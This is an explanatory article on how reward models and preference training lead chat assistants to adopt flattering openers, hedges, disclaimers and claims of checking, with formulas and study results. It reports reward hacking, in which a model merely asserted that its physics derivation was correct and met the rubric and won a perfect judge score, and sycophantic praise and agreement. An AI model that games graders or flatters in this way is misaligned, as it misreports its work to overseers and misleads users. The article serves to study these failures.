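# Stock hedges, disclaimers and flattering openers favored by reward models

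## The phrases in question and how preference training works

Developers build a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two broad stages. They first train a large language model to predict text, then adjust it using judgments about which of its answers are better. This second stage, preference training, makes the model far more useful, but the trained model often uses stock phrases, which fit almost any answer and add no information to it. Researchers noticed the problem early. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, lists "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the mistakes those models still made.

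Suppose someone asks how long it takes to hard-boil an egg. A plain answer would be "Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water, then into cold water." A padded one might run:

> "Great question! It may be that ten to twelve minutes in boiling water is enough, then into cold water. Please note that I am not a food safety professional, so consult one if you have any concerns. I have double-checked this answer and it is accurate and complete. I hope this helps!"

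The cooking advice is the same in both. "Great question!" is an opener, a stock phrase that starts an answer and often praises the user or the question. (Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses nearly the same words as its example of a model flattering a user.) "It may be that" is a hedge, wording that weakens a claim. The sentence about food safety professionals is a disclaimer, which warns the reader or limits responsibility. "I have double-checked this answer" begins a claim of checking, which states that the answer is correct, complete or meets the requirements. "I hope this helps!" is a closer.

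### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training starts with raters, the people who compare or score answers. For the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. Each rater saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. Ranking four answers yields six pairs with a winner and a loser, and ranking nine yields 36. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They were mostly not the people who had written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's idea of a good answer may differ from what the user wanted. A rater who doesn't need the answer may well have more patience for pleasantries than a user who does.

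A reward model turns these choices into numbers. Developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and adjust it until winners tend to score above losers. The adjustment rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. In the version that opens the derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every item has a hidden strength *p*, and a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability

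$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where *r* can be any number, gives the form that reward models use:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The training loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$, which is larger when the loser has the higher score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this training as logistic regression on score differences.

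The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. A raw score of 4.2 therefore has no meaning by itself and can't show how much "Great question!" adds. To measure that, one can score the same answer with and without the phrase. The difference is the phrase's premium, the extra reward for including it. A premium of 0.2 corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 55% for the version with the phrase. The training labels don't isolate the phrase in this way. Raters choose between whole answers without giving reasons, so if the better answers happen to open with praise more often, the fitted model can end up rewarding the praise itself.

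Developers can also do without a fitted reward model and prompt a language model to do the judging. In its simplest form such an LLM judge reads two answers and names the better one. For training, developers often give it a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually weighted. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, and marked each as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The judge then decides yes or no on every criterion. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, combine the decisions like this:

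$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Pitfalls have negative weights.

One question in their health data is from someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. The rubric gives 9 points for direct instruction on relief and posture, and 6 for advice to text less and call more. It deducts 5 if the answer doesn't recommend professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse or numbness develops. The full rubric may have more criteria, but under these three alone, an answer with only good advice on relief and posture would score (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27. Adding a sentence about when to see a professional would raise the score to 0.60.

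The judge determines how precise that sentence has to be. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. On science answers, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, credited a criterion that the majority rejected in 19.8% of its decisions. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, did so in 5.5%. A common error was to accept an answer that stayed on topic without making the precise claim. A judge with that weakness could give full credit for "consult a professional if you have any concerns", which mentions neither tingling nor numbness. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat the rubric score as a proxy for quality, like the score from a reward model, another kind of grader.

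The last step trains the policy, the language model that will eventually answer users. The policy writes an answer, the grader returns a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO for InstructGPT. The rubric experiments use GRPO, which samples several answers to one prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. To stop the policy from drifting too far in pursuit of a flawed score, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty, so that the main quantity to maximize was

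$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, the two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the current policy and its starting version assign to that answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The grader gives one score for the complete answer. As Wang and colleagues point out, that score does not show which words raised it. When an answer scores high, training makes everything in it more probable, including the opener. Over many updates, even a small scoring advantage for an opener can make the model use it routinely.

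### Four lookalikes

Hedges can be useful. "It may be that" would help the reader of the egg answer if the model used those words only when it was unsure. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents a way to train this behavior. The procedure samples a model's answers repeatedly, uses contradictions among them to estimate its confidence in each assertion, and picks the wording from a fixed table of confidence bands. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers teaches the model to hedge in proportion to its confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated unless researchers prompt or train for it, so the strength of the wording is a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right. One likely reason, given in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods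 for Large Language Models* (2026), is that stated confidence may reflect a communication style the model learned in training, in which case the hedge is a stock phrase.

The same disclaimer can be padding in one answer and sound advice in another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who gets dizzy on standing up. The approved answer explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure is a typical cause and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. The rejected answer gives only a diagnosis. In another example, a user asks whether to buy a certain stock. The rejected answer opens by saying that the model is not a licensed financial adviser and then offers only generalities. The approved answer also recommends a professional, but it says index funds are the better choice for most people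 and offers to lay out the case for and against the stock. Unlike a routine disclaimer, which could be added to any answer in the field, a needed warning tells the reader which symptoms or risks call for action.

The same document calls for a concise disclaimer on medical, legal and financial questions in general. A model may therefore produce disclaimers because its developer wrote a rule, so frequent disclaimers are weak evidence that raters or graders like them.

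*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates praise from agreement, which researchers often group together as sycophancy. In its example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model could call the user brilliant and answer 5, which is both praise and agreement, but it could also praise the user and answer 6, or answer 5 without praise. The team averaged a model's internal activations over answers with and without each behavior, and took the difference between the two averages as that behavior's direction. Pushing the activations along the praise direction made praise more frequent and barely changed agreement with false beliefs. Pushing them along the agreement direction made that agreement more frequent and barely changed praise. The pattern held in three models from two families, so a fix for false agreement may not also remove openers such as "Great question!".

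Praise can also be deserved, so Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured it against the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability. Warm congratulations for a correct sum would be appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. By this measure, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry, so these averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. They also cover any praise of the user, a much wider category than openers.

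A grader can mistake a claim of checking for an actual check. Wang and colleagues set a physics task that required a derivation. One trained model described the derivation instead of writing it out, then asserted that its answer was factual, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The LLM judge gave it a perfect score of 1.000. Another model wrote explicit formulas and got 0.648. The first result is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. An actual check leaves something that a reader can follow, such as units carried through a calculation or a result substituted back into the equation. The researchers applied the same idea in stricter instructions for their final evaluation, which required the judge to quote supporting text for each criterion about content and to give no credit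 for assertions of correctness alone.

### Who prizes the phrase?

The question has three measurable versions, and their answers can differ. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured all three for jargon, which is a style rather than a stock phrase, but the same tests work for both.

| Question | Measurement | Result for jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Do raters choose it when it is the only difference? | Raters vote on counterfactual pairs | Raters preferred the jargon version 20.9% of the time |
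| Does it occur more often in chosen answers? | Researchers count training pairs in which only one answer has it | The answer with jargon was the winner in 54.4% of such pairs |
| Does the grader score it higher? | The grader scores the counterfactual pairs | Reward models preferred the jargon version 47.5% of the time |

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the feature being tested. To make each pair, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer with more jargon, then rewrite the result in plain words, so that both versions would show the effects of machine rewriting. In one example, plain words about healthy blood pressure became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority judgment was used. The training count comes from 2,500 pairs in the dataset used to train all four reward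 models.

Judging by the training data alone, people mildly like jargon. The same people might judge it quite differently in isolation, and raters in the controlled test rejected it about four times in five. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon stands out when it is the only difference, whereas in ordinary pairs it is mixed with other features. For instance, an expert's answer probably contains more technical terms and is also more often right. Part of the gap may also arise because the two measurements used different questions and different raters.

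The reward models' rate of 47.5% is below half, so they do not favor jargon outright, but it is more than twice the raters' rate, so they accept jargon in many cases where people would not. Whether they prize jargon therefore depends on whether the baseline is an even split or the human rate. Both comparisons matter when training a policy, because the first determines whether the phrase gains reward at all and the second measures the reward models' error.

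Counterfactual pairs also isolate a feature only if the rewriting changes nothing else. For the feature they call sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the answer more agreeable, for example by validating the user's perspective and mirroring the user's language. The sample result includes "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and describes the question as insightful. A vote on that pair measures the effect of praise and agreement together, so it cannot show how much an opener alone raises preference for an answer.

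## Theory: how a small reward for a phrase turns it into a habit

A model can learn to open most of its answers with "Great question!" even if no rater cares about the words. First, the reward model learns to score answers with such openers slightly higher, because those answers tend to be better. The policy then learns to use the openers far more often than such a small difference in reward would suggest.

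### A premium from indifferent raters

Suppose a developer collects pairs of answers from two models, one better than the other, and looks at the pairs in which exactly one answer has an opener. In 70% of these pairs the opener is in the better model's answer. The raters ignore openers entirely and pick the better model's answer 80% of the time. An answer with an opener can therefore win in two ways: it is the better one and the raters get it right, or it is the worse one and they get it wrong. Its overall win rate is

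$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

A scorer that sees only the opener has to explain this 62% with the opener alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model it needs a premium *d* with $\sigma(d) = 0.62$, so

$$d = \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49$$

A real reward model also sees the rest of the answer. If it could always tell which answer came from the better model, it would learn no premium, because the opener predicts nothing once quality is known. Suppose instead that it forms a verdict on which answer is better, and that this verdict is right only some of the time, regardless of where the opener is. Fitting the opener and the verdict together gives these premiums:

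| How often the quality verdict is right | Premium for the opener |
|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0 |

A verdict that is right nine times out of ten still leaves half the premium in place. Statisticians call this residual confounding. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with 120 simulated summer days on which heat drove up both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, producing a correlation of .49 between them. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure, only lowered the correlation to .33, while controlling for the recorded temperature removed it (−.02). Larger samples made the false link more likely to pass a significance test.

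Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, developed a general theory of the effect. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, and they too assumed that raters ignore the irrelevant feature. When score differences are small, the learned weights $\theta$ approximately satisfy

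$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference between winner and loser on each feature, and $\Sigma$ describes how those differences vary together. An irrelevant feature can gain weight because winners have it more often than losers, or because it goes along with quality. Both are properties of the data source, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't help.

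With $\beta$ set to 1, the opener-only scorer has $\mu = 0.62 - 0.38 = 0.24$ and a weight of 0.48, close to the exact 0.49. If the scorer also has a perfect measure of quality, the two effects cancel and the weight is zero. The premium in this example therefore comes from the part of quality that the scorer does not measure. The theorem allows this exception because it holds "generically".

In the extreme case, a grader can score text almost entirely by whether a phrase is present. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) considers a model that scores reasoning steps, trained on data where steps with some feature are nearly always labeled "correct" and steps without it are nearly always labeled "incorrect". The best prediction of correctness is then roughly the probability that the feature is present, regardless of the logic of the reasoning.

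Something like the invented example also happens in real training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training on pairs of answers in which one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. The trained model agreed with users more when the chosen answers came from OLMo-2-7B, the more sycophantic of the two, than when the roles were reversed. The gap was modest, and the trait was agreement rather than a stock phrase, but the trained model still picked up a habit of the preferred model from data that was not about that habit.

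One countermeasure is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with the winner chosen by coin flip. In the opener-only case, adding one tie for each original pair would lower the opener's win rate to 56% and its premium to 0.24. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tested ties on a small Llama model, with emojis as the irrelevant feature. During training, the safer answer always won and usually had more emojis. When the researchers reversed the emoji pattern, the model picked the safer answer 59.3% of the time after training with 500 random ties, and 68.4% after training with 500 ties whose two answers the model had scored far apart. These ties were easy to make because removing emojis doesn't change an answer's substance. In general, developers can match two answers only as closely as their best measure of quality allows,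 a limit discussed in the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*.

Raters may also like openers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes agreement with users' false beliefs and proposes a statistic for rater bias. The statistic is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, taken over every pair in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. If it is positive and the Bradley–Terry model fits, agreeing answers get higher rewards on average. But the same statistic for openers in the invented example is $0.7 \ln 4 - 0.3 \ln 4 \approx 0.55$, although those raters are indifferent to openers. A positive value is therefore not enough to conclude that people like the phrase.

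Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, since a rater who shares the user's misconception will favor agreement. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers often collect preferences this way, by asking users to choose between two answers to their own query. Praise might well have a similar advantage, since "Great question!" is more flattering to a rater who asked the question.

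### From half a point to most answers

The second step starts from the training objective in the previous section, reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the starting model. The policy that maximizes it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Take two versions of an answer that differ only in the opener. Their rewards differ by *d*, so training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{d/\beta}$. If the premium is the same everywhere, and the starting model uses openers equally often in good and bad answers, the overall odds of an opener change by the same factor:

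$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{start}}}{1-p_{\text{start}}}\; e^{d/\beta}$$

Suppose 2% of the starting model's answers have an opener, which is odds of 1 to 49. With $\beta = 0.1$, a premium of 0.49 multiplies those odds by about 134, which raises them to about 2.7 to 1, so 73% of answers now have an opener.

| Penalty strength β | Rate with premium 0.49 | Rate with premium 0.24 |
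|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 73% |

The right-hand column shows the case where the reward model judges quality correctly 90% of the time. That improvement matters a great deal at $\beta = 0.1$, but halving the penalty cancels it. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying all rewards by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce policies with very different habits.

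Repeated rounds compound the effect. If a developer trains with $\beta = 0.2$ and then trains the resulting model again in the same way, the rate rises from 2% to 19% after the first round and 73% after the second. Training a successor on a model's answers can also raise the successor's starting rate.

The penalty helps explain why training favors stock phrases so strongly. A model that started at 2% and now always used the opener would incur a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 50$, or 0.39, which is less than the 0.49 it would gain. If the model instead learned to always produce a correct derivation that it initially produced once in a million attempts, the penalty would be $0.1 \times \ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or 1.38, so the derivation would need a far larger reward to be worthwhile. The penalty for stock phrases is smaller because the starting model already produces them far more often. They are also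 short and require no knowledge of the subject. And since an opener fits any prompt, what the model learns from one prompt carries over easily to the next, whereas a good derivation helps with one kind of problem.

An answer that is rare in the starting model can still become common if its reward is high enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a case with three possible answers, two starting at 49% each and one at 2%. The rare answer is the least acceptable, with a true value of 0.4 against 0.9 and 0.6 for the other two, but 40% of the reward comes from an irrelevant feature that gives the rare answer the highest total. The reward looks sound on typical samples because it ranks the two common answers correctly, but strong optimization shifts probability to the rare one.

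### Choosing the best of 16 samples

Developers can also leave the model as it is, sample several answers and return the one with the highest reward. This method, called best-of-*n*, has a hard ceiling for any phrase, since it can't return an opener that none of the samples contains. If each sample has a 2% chance of an opener, the chance that at least one of 16 has it is

$$1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 0.28$$

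No premium can push the rate above 28%. With a premium of 0.49, only about 4% of the selected answers would have an opener, if the rest of the score varies between samples on a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Reaching 73% would take at least 65 samples, however large the premium.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a more general limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which is the average of the log-ratio in the training penalty. For best-of-*n*, this divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.84 for 16 samples. Raising the opener's frequency from 2% to 73% while changing nothing else requires a divergence of 2.29, which is more than best-of-16 can reach.

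Best-of-*n* can still make answers worse, even though it limits how common a phrase can become. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers from a small Llama model. On grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. As the number of candidates grew, the reward model more often chose an unusual answer that it had overrated.

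This is over-optimization. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with showing that it occurs in both best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. In both, the learned reward keeps rising while a stronger reference reward eventually falls. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO degrades in a similar way as the policy moves further from its starting point, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes over-optimization to errors in the reward model. These errors may average out over ordinary answers, but optimization favors answers whose scores are too high. A small undeserved reward for an opener is an error of this kind, and the policy can exploit it in every answer.

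### How GRPO reinforces a phrase that only some samples contain

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyze the standard version of GRPO, in which an answer with reward $r_i$ has an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in its group of samples and *s* is the standard deviation.

If one of 16 sampled answers has an opener and all are otherwise equally good, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. Training then makes the answer with the opener more probable, opener included, and the others less probable. Because the advantage calculation divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a premium of 0.001 for the opener would give the same advantages as one of 0.49.

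GRPO can favor the opener over its absence only when some of the 16 samples in a group have it and others don't. At a starting rate of 2%, 28% of groups contain at least one opener, by the same arithmetic as best-of-16. But GRPO changes the model after each batch, so a phrase that earns a higher reward in a few groups becomes more common and appears in more groups later, and the 28% ceiling no longer holds.

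Vojnovic and Yun calculate where this process settles when only two answers are possible. For $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting rate of 2%, their formulas give the higher-scoring answer a final rate of 90% with groups of two and 99% with very large groups, however small its lead in score. Under the exponential formula, a lead of 0.001 would leave the rate at 2%. GRPO's penalty has a different form, so the two values of $\beta$ are not strictly comparable. Dropping the division by the standard deviation and switching to the ordinary KL penalty restores behavior like that of the exponential formula.

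Real samples also differ in quality, so the size of the premium matters again. If these quality differences have a standard deviation of one point, a premium of 0.49 adds only about half a point to the advantage. If they are large enough that the version with the opener scores higher in only 62% of pairs, the formula for groups of two gives a final rate of 60%.

The growth is slow at first. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares GRPO to natural selection and derives a law of motion for the share of bad answers. Applied to a rewarded phrase with rate *p*, it becomes

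$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,(f_{\text{with}} - f_{\text{without}})$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and the *f* terms are the average advantages with and without the phrase. For a given gap in advantage, the rate changes about 160 times faster at 50% than at 2%. A developer who inspects an early checkpoint could easily miss a phrase that is about to take off.

This can happen even if the grader gives only rewards of 0 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that GRPO with such rewards settles at a higher success rate than the starting model's. "Success" here means whatever the grader rewards, which can include merely claiming to have checked the answer.

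### When the numbers fail

The figure of 73% depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the premium is the same for every prompt. Suppose instead that the reward model gives an opener a premium of 0.98 on half of all prompts and nothing on the other half. The average premium is still 0.49, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the opener would appear in 99.7% of answers to the first half and 2% of answers to the second, or 51% overall. The average premium can therefore predict the final rate poorly, and a phrase can appear in nearly every answer to one kind of prompt even when the average premium is moderate.

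The formula also assumes complete optimization. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and a network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes unlimited comparison data and exact optimization. The 73% is best read as the value training pushes toward.

The assumption most likely to mislead is that nothing else changes. For a feature that is either present or absent, Shapira and colleagues derive the exact shift without assuming a constant premium. In the notation used here, the odds of the feature multiply by

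$$\frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over answers with it}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over answers without it}}$$

These averages also reflect everything else about the answers. Suppose the premium for an opener is zero, but the starting model's answers with openers score 0.2 higher for other reasons, such as being more thorough. With $\beta = 0.1$, the opener would still rise from 2% to 13%. Counterfactual pairs would correctly show that the grader doesn't reward the phrase, but the phrase would spread anyway. When $\beta$ is small, a few very high-scoring answers can also dominate the averages, so the phrase's frequency may not change in the direction the mean rewards suggest.

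Shapira and colleagues tested whether the theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect, using answers that agree with a user's false belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-*n* selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment did not test the size of the effect or involve stock phrases. Training runs in which researchers add a known reward for a phrase come closer to testing the formula itself.

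Removing the extra reward for one feature can also cause a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from its reward. The model gave shorter answers, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A developer who penalizes "Great question!" would therefore need to check how else the policy's behavior changes.

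## What people's votes show about openers, closers and tone

People have voted on hundreds of thousands of pairs of chatbot answers, and several teams have searched those votes for features that winning answers share. Nobody added or removed a phrase in these comparisons to test its effect, so winning answers may contain more praise because people like it, because better models write it, or because longer answers have more room for it.

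### Flattery in HUMAINE

Prolific runs HUMAINE, an ongoing study of how people compare AI models. Prolific sells the services of paid raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that crowds judge well. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method. A participant chats with two anonymous models at once, on any topic, for at least three turns. Every message goes to both models, so the user's side of the conversation is identical. The participant then picks an overall winner and compares the models on four dimensions, such as task performance and communication style. Prolific pays £9 an hour and recruits in the UK and the US across age groups, ethnicities and political affiliations. By June 2026, according to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, the current run covered 23,707 people, 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

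A language model scored the conversations for traits such as goal achievement and sycophancy. Prolific calls it a "taste win" when the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery, and a "cheap win" when a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. The main finding is that taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.39 to 2.60.

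The 2.5 to 1 ratio probably leaves out most of the votes. Prolific estimates that surface features decided 6.6% of contests in mid-2025, rising toward 9% in 2026. If these contests are the smaller side of the ratio, the two sides together make up only 23% to 31% of all contests. In many of the others, the more effective answer may also have been the more flattering one, so the vote can't show which quality the rater cared about. The ratio is good evidence that flattery seldom makes a weak answer win, but flattery could still decide a close contest.

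Prolific therefore also estimated how much each trait changes the odds of winning. The figures below are for an answer that exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on the trait:

| Trait | All votes pooled | Model strength held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal achievement | × 1.49 | × 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | × 1.33 | × 1.12 |
| Length | × 0.94 | × 0.96 |

The second column shows why Prolific thinks the votes still teach sycophancy. A reward model is trained on answers without the names of the models that wrote them, so it learns something close to the pooled figure. In the units of a premium, the pooled effect is 0.29, and the effect with model strength held fixed is 0.11. Suppose a phrase initially appeared in 2% of answers and raised an answer's sycophancy score by one standard deviation. Under the exponential formula from the previous section, with β = 0.1, the pooled premium would raise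 the phrase's rate to 26%, and the smaller premium would raise it to 6%. "Great question!" is unlikely to raise the score that much, so the comparison between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

Prolific attributes the inflated pooled figure to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but in a simple regression that pattern would lower the figure. Weak models mostly lose, so their flattery would make flattery look like a losing trait. The pooled figure would be inflated only if the models that win more often also flatter more, as in the invented example where the better model wrote most of the openers.

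Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this description. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared its answers to 500 prompts with GPT-4o's. For every 100 prompts, Gemini gave the more complimentary answer in about 55 more cases than GPT-4o did. Petrova and colleagues ranked the same model first of 28. Prolific ranks it fifth, but tenth in an experimental ranking that removes the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. A reward model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's wins could easily learn to favor compliments, even though the later Gemini 3.1 Pro tops both of Prolific's rankings and compliments the user's question only slightly more than GPT-4o does.

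Prolific's adjusted ranking is almost the same as the ordinary one, with a correlation of 0.99. A leaderboard would therefore do little to reveal the problem. If every model became more flattering at once, their relative positions would barely change. Prolific has not seen such a drift so far, and the correlation between release order and sycophancy is about 0.01.

The smaller effect, × 1.12, is harder to attribute to other causes. Length can't account for it, since longer answers win slightly less often. Sycophancy is also almost uncorrelated with goal achievement (0.04), and controlling for goal achievement doesn't change sycophancy's effect. But Prolific could predict only about 66% of votes from everything it measured, so much of what decides a vote is missing from the analysis. If flattering answers also tend to fit the user's situation better in ways the scores miss, that better fit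 explains part of the effect. The sycophancy score also covers a whole conversation, including both "Great question!" and praise for a terrible business plan, so the effect of an opener alone could be larger, smaller or zero.

### Hearts for goodbyes

One study followed a single stock closing phrase from people's reactions through to the habits of a trained model. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart, using a million messages, 10% of which had one.

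They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
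| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received a heart. Training made the phrase nearly four times as common. The most heavily trained model said goodbye to people who had typed gibberish, and repeated it turn after turn. In another example, a model answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day.

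Users were already giving more hearts to messages with goodbyes before Meta trained any reward model on those clicks. The reward model therefore learned its preference for this closer from a real pattern in what users did. If the preference had originated in the reward model, the phrase would have scored well even though messages containing it received no more hearts than others.

Han and colleagues observed that people often give a heart to close a conversation on a warm note. The end of a chat can therefore produce both the goodbye and the heart, and the heart may mean "thanks, I'm done" more than "I enjoyed that sentence". It doesn't show that users like being told "bye". Training mistakenly turned a sign that a conversation had ended well into a reward for ending conversations.

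Goodbyes also seem to have earned few of the extra hearts. The share of messages with "bye" rose by about two percentage points between the first and last versions. Even if every added goodbye had received hearts at twice the usual rate, the overall rate would have risen by about 2%, but it rose by 28%. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

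Topic is the most serious confounder in the heart data. Unlike paired votes, hearts come from separate conversations, and they cluster in emotional ones, where a warm farewell is also more natural. Differences between companies' models can't explain the pattern, because all the messages came from Meta's assistant. Length probably doesn't explain it either, since the most heavily trained model's answers were 2% shorter than the baseline's.

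Paid raters would probably not produce this association, because they compare answers and have no conversation to leave. A separate reward model, trained on annotators' judgments of helpfulness, gave the three versions average scores of 1.53, 1.46 and 1.28, and the version that earned the most hearts scored lowest. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many closing questions like "How can I help you further?" Users' reactions favored the closer that ends the chat but not the one that prolongs it.

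### Tone on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public submit prompts, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Its operators use the votes to rank models with the Bradley–Terry formula. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to that formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, each $z_k$ is a difference in style between the two answers, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that difference. For length, $z_k$ is the difference divided by the combined length of both answers, then put on a standard scale. A gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore matters far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

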